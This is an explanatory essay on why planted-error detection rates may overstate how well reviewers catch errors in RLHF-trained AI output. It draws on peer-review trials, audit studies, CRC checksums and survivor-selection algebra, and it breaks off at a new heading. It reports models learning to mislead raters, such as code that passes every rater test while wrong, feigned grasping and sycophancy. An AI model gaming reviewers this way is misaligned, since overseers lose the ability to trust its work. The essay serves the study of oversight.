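# Planted errors and errors selected to pass review: what human detection rates say about checking optimized AI output

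## Two ways an error can reach a reviewer

A planted-error study measures how well people check work. An experimenter puts known errors into a research paper, an audit file or a computer program, gives it to reviewers and counts how many of the errors they report. The share they catch is called the detection rate. Nobody can calculate this rate for ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

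Reviewers now also check text and code that AI systems write, and developers have trained some of those systems on the verdicts of human raters. This training makes outputs that raters approve more likely and outputs that they reject less likely. Unlike a planted error, an error that remains after training has in effect already got past reviewers many times.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in AI output than of the errors planted in a study. The detection rate from a planted-error study would then be an upper bound on the rate for AI output. This depends on several separate claims about experimenters, reviewers and training, any of which could be false.

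### Planting errors and counting them

The experimenter starts with work that is sound, or at least well understood, and inserts errors in chosen places. In a medical paper, one error might be a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers assess the altered work as they usually would, and the experimenter checks each review against the list of inserted errors to see which ones the reviewer found. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial of this kind at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In the trial, 607 peer reviewers were each to review the same three papers, all of which contained nine major and five minor errors of method.

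Planting errors is useful because the experimenter knows how many there are to find. A reviewer who reports three of nine major errors has a detection rate of one in three. But the rate depends on which errors the experimenter chose. The same reviewers, working just as hard, would have a higher detection rate if the errors were glaring than if they were obscure.

Detection rates also depend on whether a study counts errors or whole outputs. A reviewer who finds one of nine errors in a paper and rejects it has caught only a ninth of the errors, but has still kept the flawed paper from passing. Experiments on AI output often ask for a single verdict on a whole answer or program, so they count wrong outputs, however many errors each one contains. They may report the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct.

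### How a rater's miss becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training a language model (a system that writes text or code in answer to a request) to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. **Outputs.** The model answers a large set of requests.
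2. **Ratings.** People judge the answers. They may mark each one right or wrong, or look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
3. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They do this because the last step needs far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people.
4. **Optimization.** The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This repeats many times, usually with no person looking at the individual answers.

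Suppose a request asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program keeps the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. Given the list 3, 7, 2, it returns 7. Given −5, −2, −9, it returns 0, which isn't on the list. The fault is in the second line, which starts from zero instead of from the first number in the list.

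A rater with a few minutes tries the input 3, 7, 2, sees the output 7 and marks the program correct. The program then enters the reward model's training data as an example of good work. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that student programmers checked code in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoiding complicated inputs.

A single mistaken mark does little harm. Other raters will judge similar programs, and if most of them try a negative number, the reward model will learn to give faulty programs low scores. A persistent miss, an error of a kind that reviewers repeatedly overlook, is more harmful. If nearly all the raters test with positive numbers, their marks agree, and the reward model learns to score the faulty program as highly as a correct one. In the fourth step, the language model then receives full reward for writing it.

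Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what the developers want, such as a correct program, and establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the judgment individual raters give under time pressure. The third, a proxy for the human reward, is the score used in training. The proxy inherits the raters' weaknesses, which earlier research suggests include overlooking subtle errors and approving flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or just long.

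A model can also exploit faults in the proxy that wouldn't fool a person. One older summarization system earned high marks on an automatic score with barely readable summaries, which a reviewer would reject at a glance. The errors that matter for human oversight are those that both the proxy and the reviewer miss.

### Planted, natural and selected errors

The program above is short enough to show three kinds of error, which differ in how they got there.

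A **planted error** is a flaw that an experimenter inserts on purpose, so its location and nature are known. For example, the experimenter takes a working program that returns the largest number in a list and changes its "greater than" sign to "less than". The program now returns the smallest number, and the experimenter knows exactly which line a reviewer should flag.

A **natural error** is a mistake by an author or model not trained to satisfy the reviewers in question. For example, a student with no reviewer in mind writes the function from scratch and sets the starting value to zero out of habit, because zero is correct for adding up a total.

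A **selected error** is one that remains, or becomes more common, because reviewers tend to approve work that contains it. During RLHF, a model writes many versions of the function. In some, the comparison is reversed, so they return 2 for the list 3, 7, 2. Raters reject these, and the model stops writing them. In others, the starting value is zero. Raters approve these, and training does not distinguish them from the correct versions.

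The student's natural error and the model's selected error are the same line of code. An error is selected if it is still in the output because of how reviewers responded to it, and no one could learn that history by reading the two programs. Evidence of selection therefore has to come from comparing whole collections of outputs, such as the wrong programs a model writes before and after training. When Wen and colleagues made that comparison, wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while some from after training passed every test.

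Researchers also have to count natural and selected errors before they can calculate a detection rate, whereas they already know how many errors they planted. Counting them requires a gold label for each output, meaning a verdict on correctness from a better source than the rater being tested. That source can be experts working without a time limit or a large suite of tests.

A bug can reach a reviewer this way without anyone intending it, because selecting outputs by rater approval keeps those whose bugs the raters missed. The model doesn't need to represent the raters or aim to fool them, and no developer chose the bug.

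### A checksum under noise and under attack

Engineers meet a clearer version of the same contrast when they protect data against corruption. A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from a message and sends with it. The receiver repeats the computation, and if the two numbers differ, something changed on the way. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common type of checksum, treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides that polynomial by a fixed one, and uses the remainder as the checksum.

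A 32-bit checksum can take about 4.3 billion values. If noise scrambles a message thoroughly, the new checksum is effectively random and matches the old one about once in 4.3 billion cases. *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations* (Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues, 2002) gives this probability as 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰. The CRC always catches a single burst of damage that spans no more than 32 bits. An engineer who tested the checksum by scrambling files at random would correctly report a detection rate above 99.9999999 percent.

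That rate holds for a particular source of errors. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) state in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that their general results assume random and independent bit errors. The results may not apply where errors follow a pattern, because every code has some patterns it cannot detect.

A toy version with a three-digit remainder shows where those patterns come from. For the message 1101 and the divisor 1011, binary division without carrying gives the remainder 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. Noise can flip those seven digits in 127 different combinations, and 15 of them, roughly one in eight, leave a message that passes the check. Someone who knows the divisor can choose such an error deliberately. For example, changing the message from 1101 to 0110 leaves the remainder at 001, because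 the changed digits form the pattern 1011, which is the divisor itself and so leaves no remainder. Sheinwald and colleagues state the general rule that an error escapes detection exactly when the pattern of flipped digits would itself pass the check.

The same arithmetic works against the full 32-bit version. *Reversing CRC* (Stigge, Plötz and colleagues, 2006) shows how to give any data any chosen checksum by adding 32 bits. The method was meant for legitimate uses, such as firmware with a checksum fixed in advance, but a forger can use it just as well. When someone picks a change to fit the checksum, the detection rate is zero, and no amount of testing with random noise would have revealed this.

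A model trained with RLHF falls somewhere between random noise and the forger. Its errors are no longer a random draw, because approval has filtered them. But the forger knows the divisor and can calculate a perfect answer, whereas training uses only the scores of the model's earlier outputs, and human reviewers are far less predictable than polynomial division. How far training moves a model's errors from noise toward forgery has to be measured.

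### The argument in five steps

The case for treating planted-error rates as upper bounds goes like this:

1. Experimenters insert planted errors without regard to what reviewers tend to miss.
2. Reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others, and go on missing them.
3. RLHF rewards approval, so a kind of error that raters miss earns more reward than a kind that they catch.
4. So the errors that remain in a model's output after training are errors that reviewers catch less often.
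5. So the detection rate for planted errors is an upper bound on the rate at which reviewers catch errors in the output of a model trained this way.

The first premise is an empirical claim about what experimenters do, and it would be false of a researcher who picked errors because they were subtle or easy to score. The second is also empirical, and testing it requires separate detection rates for each kind of error. Schroter and colleagues report that detection rates differed in the *BMJ* trial, where reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error in all three papers.

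Premise 3 is partly true by definition, because the reward in RLHF is a prediction of approval. The rest is empirical and depends on whether the reward model learns which errors raters persistently miss, and whether training optimizes the reward strongly enough for the difference in reward to change what the model writes.

Step 4 is an inference from steps 2 and 3. Researchers can use simple algebra to calculate the size of the drop it predicts from how often reviewers miss each kind of error and how strongly training favours approved work. They can also test the step directly by having people review the same model's wrong outputs from before and after training. The step makes a claim about the mix of errors, not their number. Training could make a model wrong less often overall and still leave errors that are harder to catch.

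Until step 5, the argument compares a model's errors after training with the same model's errors before training. The conclusion instead compares the errors after training with errors that an experimenter invented. This follows only if the model's errors before training were no easier to catch than planted ones, or at least not so much easier that the model's errors are still easier to catch after training. Premise 1 is supposed to establish this, but an experimenter who ignores what reviewers miss can still plant errors that are harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own. It is a separate empirical question which of the two are harder to catch.

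## What selection does to a detection rate, in theory

The fourth step of the argument is that reviewers catch the errors that remain after training on approval less often. Elementary algebra gives the size of the drop, which is easiest to see in a simpler process than training. In this process, one group of reviewers checks a batch of flawed outputs once and discards every output in which they find the error. A second group of similar reviewers then checks the rest, and will usually catch a smaller share of the errors than the first group.

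### Errors that survive a review

Suppose each flawed output contains exactly one error, so the number of errors equals the number of flawed outputs. Each kind of error has a detection probability d, the chance that a reviewer picked at random from the pool will catch it. Across the batch, d has a mean m, which is the ordinary detection rate, and a variance V, which measures how much the kinds of error differ in how easy they are to catch.

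An error survives the review with probability 1 − d. Hard errors therefore make up more of the survivors than they did of the original batch, and the new detection rate is an average of d weighted by 1 − d:

detection rate among survivors = average of d(1 − d) ÷ average of (1 − d)

The bottom of that fraction is 1 − m. The top is m minus the average of d², and the average of d² is m² + V, so the top comes to m(1 − m) − V. Dividing gives

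**detection rate among survivors = m − V / (1 − m)**

Since V can't be negative, one round of review never makes the survivors easier for the same pool of reviewers to catch.

In an invented example with three equally common kinds of error, reviewers catch the easy kind 60 percent of the time, the medium kind 30 percent and the hard kind 10 percent. The mean is 33 percent and the variance is 0.042, so the formula gives a detection rate of 0.333 − 0.042/0.667, or 27 percent, for errors that survive one review. If an output has to pass ten independent reviews, an easy error has about one chance in ten thousand of getting through and a hard one has about one in three. Almost all the surviving errors are hard ones, and an eleventh reviewer would catch only about 12 percent of the survivors.

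Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved the same result for software in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, expressing it in terms of the probability of missing a fault. They also applied it to data from computer science students who had looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, with eight faults in each. Some students read the code and others tested the programs. The data give the share of participants who missed each fault.

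The 27 checkers caught 57 percent of the faults on average, but all of them caught one particular fault and 81 percent missed another. From these figures, the survivor formula predicts that a second checker would catch only 43 percent of the faults that a first checker had missed. For the 36 testers, the predicted fall is from 52 to 37 percent. Each fault's detection rate among the checkers comes from only 27 people, so some of the variation between faults is sampling noise, but that noise would explain only about a tenth of the variance. Both predictions assume that two people checking the same fault succeed or fail independently.

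### Persistent misses and chance misses

If V is zero, selection does not change the detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch every kind of error with the same probability, one in three, because their attention lapses at random. Their detection rate on a first reading is 33 percent, as in the example with three kinds, but the errors they miss are no harder to catch than the ones they find. Ten reviews would leave fewer than 2 percent of the errors, compared with almost 13 percent in that example, and the eleventh reviewer would still catch a third of what remained.

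Lapses like these are chance misses. The reviewer overlooked the error on that occasion, and the next reviewer has the usual odds of finding it. A persistent miss, in these terms, belongs to a kind of error with a low d. Only persistent misses can be selected, because selection needs some property of the error itself that makes approval more likely. (Researchers have tested this contrast by training models against automatic checkers with random or systematic faults.)

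Two groups of reviewers with the same detection rate in a planted-error study can thus have very different rates after selection, because V can differ between them. A study's estimate of V depends on how finely it divides errors into kinds. Littlewood and colleagues sorted their faults into two classes, depending on whether the code dealt with a particular way of labelling train routes. Checkers missed 70 percent of the faults in the route-labelling code and 33 percent of the others. If every fault in a class were equally hard to find, the predicted detection rate for faults that got past the checkers would be 51 percent. The data on individual faults give a prediction of 43 percent, so the two-class estimate leaves out more than half of the drop caused by selection.

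Software testers knew a practical version of this well before RLHF existed. Boris Beizer called it the pesticide paradox in the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*, in a passage that textarcana (2011) transcribed in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with, which is the survivor formula in words. He then added a corollary that is closer to training. Test suites wear out because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits and stop writing the bugs they hear about. The better the feedback, the faster the suite loses its power to find bugs. Beizer thought this made an old suite's record a poor guide to how well the suite works now, though he didn't think testing was futile, since the software does improve.

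The effect can be large in big systems. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, modelled bugs that random tests trigger with widely differing probabilities. Each bug's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of tests, but the program's failure rate falls only in rough inverse proportion to that number, because testing tends to remove the frequently triggered bugs first and leave the rare ones. They compare this to a faster fox catching the slower rabbits first, raising the average speed of those left.

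### Training on approval

A review either removes an output or leaves it alone, whereas training changes how probable each output is. Developers usually limit this change so that training for reward doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old probability.

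*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, includes a short derivation of the best possible solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. That is so only if reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every output. Rearranged, the condition reads

**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)**

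where ∝ means "is proportional to", because the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong push towards reward. Actual training algorithms only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so the formula describes what training aims at and not necessarily where it ends up.

If the reward is the probability of approval, a wrong output earns 1 − d, which for the same three kinds of error is 0.4 for the easy kind, 0.7 for the middling kind and 0.9 for the hard kind. Correct outputs also earn 0.9 in this example, because reviewers sometimes reject good work. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of easy errors by about 7, of middling errors by about 33, and of hard errors and correct outputs by about 90, before rescaling. The detection rate among wrong outputs falls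 from 33 to 18 percent.

| | Chance of detection | Share of errors at the start | After one review | After ten reviews | After reward training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 60% | 33% | 20% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| Middling errors | 30% | 33% | 35% | 7% | 25% |
| Hard errors | 10% | 33% | 45% | 92% | 69% |
| Detection rate | | 33% | 27% | 12% | 18% |

The value of β is invented, like the other values, and the detection rate depends on it. With β = 1 the rate falls only to 29 percent, and with β = 0.1 it falls to 13 percent. Passing three independent reviews would lower it to 19 percent. Training and repeated review have similar effects because passing n reviews multiplies an error's probability by (1 − d)ⁿ, which is the training formula with the logarithm of the approval probability as the reward and 1/n as β.

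Developers may also train in several rounds, each time measuring drift from the latest model instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β/k, so two rounds at β = 0.2 would bring the detection rate to 13 percent. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a single round at a lower β, which the formula can't explain.

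### Harder errors, but fewer of them?

The undetected-error share is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved. It equals the error rate times the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve. Training can lower the error rate while raising the false approval rate, so fewer errors may get past reviewers even if the detection rate falls.

In the example, the detection rate falls to 18 percent whatever share of outputs was correct at the start, because correct outputs affect the rescaling of every kind of error equally. The undetected-error share, however, depends on that starting share. If 60 percent of outputs start out correct, reviewers initially approve two thirds of the 40 percent that are wrong, so the undetected-error share is 27 percent. Training raises the share of correct outputs to 76 percent. Reviewers then miss 82 percent of the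 errors, but only 24 percent of outputs are wrong, so the undetected-error share falls to 20 percent. People who rely on this model are better off, although its remaining errors are much harder to catch.

If only 10 percent of outputs start out correct, the same training raises that share to just 19 percent, and the undetected-error share rises from 60 to 67 percent. With these numbers, the undetected-error share stays the same if the model starts out correct about 22 percent of the time. A weak model on a difficult task has few correct outputs to amplify, so it gains approval mostly by replacing errors that are easy to detect with errors that are hard to detect.

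The results above assume that reviewers rate correct work as highly as the best-hidden errors. They may rate it lower, because a correct answer can be hedged or hard to follow where a wrong one is fluent. If correct outputs earned a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model that started at 60 percent correct would end at 53 percent, and its undetected-error share would rise from 27 to 38 percent, but the detection rate would still be 18 percent. A detection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether training made a model's output safer to rely on.

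### From rater bias to reward

The worked example assumes that the reward matches the raters' approval, including its weak spots. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines the link between reward and approval for one kind of failure, sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Their first theorem generalizes the arithmetic above. Training changes the average of any trait by the covariance between that trait and the weight exp(reward/β), divided by the average weight. If the trait is d and the weight is 1 − d, the covariance is −V and the result is the survivor formula. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows the trait. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is therefore little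 sycophancy for training to amplify, even when the reward favours it.

Shapira and colleagues then ask where such a reward would come from. They take the rated pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the average favours agreement and the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the learned reward will favour agreement too. The average can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few overwhelming preferences for the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

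Raters may lean towards agreement because the agreeing answer feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, though they don't test this. A rater with the same false belief would be a pure case of a persistent miss, since checking the same answer more carefully wouldn't help.

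To see how common the tilt is in practice, they added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and they scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then applied best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful on the rest.

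This supports the claim that optimization amplifies whatever the reward favours. It is weaker evidence that the reward model learned the tilt from raters, because the experiment scored answers with finished reward models and didn't ask people to judge the same answers. On most questions the tilt was towards correction, so selection made some errors more common and others rarer. Whether a given error is selected depends on the question and how raters respond to it, which a single figure for "human weakness" would miss.

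### Goodhart's law and the reward model's own mistakes

Many people would call this Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, was narrower. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, with different consequences for detection rates.

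In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores selects for favorable noise as well as real quality. In a review, some of that noise comes from chance misses, which disappear when someone else checks the output, and some comes from misses that persist across reviewers. The extremal variant occurs when optimization produces outputs so unlike earlier ones that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The causal variant comes from changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as the forger did with the checksum.

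In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model can be trusted under this kind of optimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgments. When they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. They attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant, because normally distributed regressional noise would only have slowed the improvement.

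The decline is weak evidence about persistent misses because Gao and colleagues' setup captures only the gap between a reward model and its raters. It leaves out the gap between the raters and what people actually want, which they list as the study's main limitation. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

The two gaps can move the detection rate in opposite directions. Suppose the reward model in the worked example has a fault and gives easy errors a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.4. Easy errors then multiply as fast as hard ones, and the detection rate after training is 34 percent, about where it started. Wen and colleagues add that the training reward is also easier to exploit than a person. The model receives that reward directly, whereas fooling a person requires a trick that still works outside the reward model. So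 a developer who sees a model exploiting its reward can't infer that its errors have become harder for people to catch.

The KL penalty for drift also doesn't reliably limit the harm from a reward model's faults. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. Optimization does little damage if the error is normally distributed, but if extreme errors are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how such errors can defeat the penalty by letting the score grow without limit while the model barely drifts. This can happen with a reward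 model's raw score, which has no upper limit, but not with an approval probability, which never exceeds one.

### Outputs that don't exist yet, and raters who change

The reweighting formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an output with a probability of zero stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the best-rewarded outputs among those to which the starting model gave a nonzero probability. Selection therefore can't produce an error that the starting model had no chance of writing, even if that error would fool every reviewer.

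Language models give very few outputs a probability of exactly zero, however, and repeated rounds can make rare ones much more common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, one round can raise an output's probability at most 148-fold. An error that appears once in a million outputs would still be rarer than one in 6,000. A second round, starting from the model the first produced, raises the limit to about 22,000-fold, enough to bring the same error to 2 percent of outputs. Reaching that limit would require nearly everything else the model writes to earn almost no reward. In practice, the model also has to produce the error during training before it can be rewarded for it, and an algorithm that samples a few thousand outputs may never encounter a one-in-a-million error.

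The formulas also treat d as fixed, but it depends on who the reviewers are and when they review. Raters who learn that programs often go wrong on negative numbers will start testing negative numbers, and an error they almost never caught becomes easy to catch. Developers can also collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate from their scaling laws that this reduces overoptimization. But new ratings from the same people, with the same habits, would correct only the reward model's mistakes about how those people rate. The new data would still include the errors they consistently miss, rated as if they were correct.

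In the railway data, selection by one group, the checkers, left faults that were, if anything, slightly easier for a different group, the testers, to find. Testers caught 52 percent of the planted faults overall, and the same arithmetic predicts that they would catch 56 percent of the faults a checker had already missed. This pattern came entirely from one of the two programs, where faults that were hard to see in the code tended to be easy to find by testing. In the other program, the faults that checkers missed were very slightly harder for testers than the average fault. The predicted drop in detection therefore applies in full only to reviewers who miss the same things as the raters whose approval shaped the output.

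## Trials that plant errors in papers and audit files

The survivor formula uses the average detection rate and its variance between kinds of error. Planted-error trials measure the average. The best-known trials come from medical journals, where editors began running experiments on their own reviewers in the 1990s. These trials produced similar results, with reviewers typically reporting between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in a paper.

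The variance is harder to extract. What the average measures is also less obvious than it looks, because a reviewer's report to an editor doesn't list everything the reviewer noticed.

### The journal trials

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, then sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average report mentioned about two of the eight weaknesses, or roughly 25 percent. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking for a signature made a significant difference.

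Martyn's *Peer review* (2011) retells the trial as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor admits that a few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors and more commented on one or two, but "quite a lot didn't detect any". Some reviewers wrote angry letters when they learned of the trick.

Also in 1998, Baxt and colleagues invented a whole manuscript with deliberate errors instead of altering a real one. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, which cites the experiment, reports that 68 percent of reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. Missing this is different from overlooking a detail of method, because whether the conclusions follow from the results is one of the first things an editor wants to know.

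*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a later, larger trial in which researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. The papers were published reports of randomized trials, all about ways of organizing clinical work. The researchers removed the authors' names and changed the titles and any mention of where the studies took place. Two researchers then read every review without knowing who had written it and counted the major errors it reported. Their counts agreed closely, and adding the minor errors to the score made no difference to the results.

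Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29 percent) in the first paper, 2.71 (30 percent) in the second and 3.0 (33 percent) in the third. The averages for the second and third papers include reviewers whom the researchers had trained after the first.

### Which errors reviewers find

How far selection could lower these rates depends on how much they differ from one error to the next. Schroter and colleagues provide some evidence on this in their 2008 analysis. Reviewers found biased randomization most often. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40 percent of those who did not, for each paper. Schroter and colleagues also warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

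These figures put rough limits on the variance. About two thirds of reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper. If the two shares were close to 60 and 40 percent, then about 53 percent of all reviewers found the biased randomization. No other error did better, and the nine together averaged 29 percent. Many sets of nine detection rates would fit those two facts, and the survivor formula gives very different predictions for them:

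| Possible detection rates for the nine errors | First reviewer | After one review | After ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 53%, the other eight at 26% | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Even steps from 53% down to 4% | 29% | 25% | 10% |
| Four at 53%, one at 46%, four never found | 29% | 19% | under 0.1% |

The first row has the smallest variance that the two facts allow, and the last row has the largest. Four errors that no reviewer ever finds would be surprising, but the middle row is plausible, and in that row the errors left after ten reviews are nearly three times as hard to catch as the original nine. All three rows have the same average, which is the figure people usually quote from this trial.

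*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a training exercise in which about 238 people judged short extracts from reports of randomized trials. Here too, they did best on randomization. Over 90 percent answered correctly about how a trial had generated its random sequence, but only 45 percent did so about blinding (who knew which treatment each patient was getting), 35 percent about outcomes, and 32 percent about participant flow (how many people entered the trial and what became of them). An answer counted as correct only if every point on a checklist was right, so a wrong answer could be a false alarm rather than a missed problem.

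Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 1.4. The errors found were therefore concentrated in some reviewers' reports. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly 25 percent of reviewers found one error or none.

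This second kind of spread does not enter the survivor formula if each new reviewer is drawn at random from the same pool. But a developer who could identify the thorough reviewers in advance, and use only them, would start with a higher detection rate and might face a different set of errors that reviewers persistently miss.

### The same error in different surroundings

Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on the rest of the paper. Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals with two versions of a randomized trial report that differed only in whether they said the treatment made a difference. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference. They were also more likely to recommend the positive version for publication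 and gave its methods higher scores, although the two methods sections were identical.

The detection probability d therefore depends on both the error and its setting. A model trained on approval could lower d without changing the error, by surrounding it with conclusions that reviewers like. The formulas can account for this if "kind of error" means the error together with its setting. But a trial that gives every reviewer the same nine errors in the same paper leaves out this part of the variance, because the setting never changes.

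### What training reviewers changes

The *BMJ* trial tested training for reviewers and used planted errors to measure its effect. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomized trial. A second group received a package based on the same materials to work through at home, and a third group received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months after that.

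| | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in paper 2, out of nine | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Recommended rejecting paper 2 | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Major errors found in paper 3, out of nine | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine planted errors. The advantage had shrunk by the third paper, partly because the untrained group did better on that paper than on the second. It was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each reviewer did at the start.

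About four in five of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. On a five-point scale of review quality, the home package raised scores on the second paper by 0.29, less than the 0.4 the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others, for a total of 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though results varied widely between studies.

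These were flaws in randomized trials, which the course taught people to appraise. If a day of relevant instruction raises the detection rate by about ten points, and much of that gain fades within months, then telling raters to be more careful probably won't do much about errors that nobody has taught them to look for. A longer course might help more. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, although people who seek out such training may differ in other ways.

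### Audit files

An audit team records its tests and evidence in working papers, which a senior auditor and then a manager check. Accounting researchers have planted errors in sample working papers and asked practising auditors to review them.

Ramsay (1994), in *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, compared how well audit seniors and managers found mechanical and conceptual errors. A reviewer can find mechanical errors by checking the file against itself, while finding conceptual errors requires judging whether the audit work supports its conclusions. Seniors were better at finding the mechanical errors, and managers were better at finding the conceptual ones. In a similar experiment, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) found that auditors who specialized in banking or health care caught more errors in files from their own industry.

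An error that gets past a senior is therefore more likely to be conceptual than an error in the original file, and managers are comparatively good at finding conceptual errors. As with the code readers and testers in the railway data, the errors that one rank misses are not necessarily harder for the other to find.

### Who chose the errors

In these trials, a specialist decided which errors to plant. The errors were therefore not random, although people sometimes call planted errors random to contrast them with errors that training has selected. Random errors would be drawn from a list of mistakes that authors really make, with common mistakes more likely to be drawn.

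In the *BMJ* trial, that specialist was Nick Black, a professor of health services research who created the test papers and had helped to initiate the study. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) describe their method more explicitly in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*. They put ten errors into each of five published neurology papers to cover a curriculum in statistics and research methods. They made the errors by deliberately breaking published guidelines on what a research report should contain.

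Errors made this way are recognizable by design. They have names, textbooks discuss them, and a reviewer who knows the guideline can find them by working down the list. Scoring also gives experimenters a reason to prefer clear errors, even if subtle ones would be more realistic. Two people have to agree on whether a review mentions the error, which is easy for "the randomization was biased" and much harder for a vague sense that an argument doesn't quite hold together.

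This gives the argument's first premise some support, though not in its usual form. The premise was that experimenters choose errors without regard to what reviewers tend to miss. These experimenters seem to have chosen errors that a competent reviewer ought to catch, which would make them easier to find than a fair sample and raise the detection rate for planted errors. But reviewers don't always catch the errors they ought to. They often missed errors about a study's context, which an expert had also chosen as worth including.

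### Reviewers who stop early

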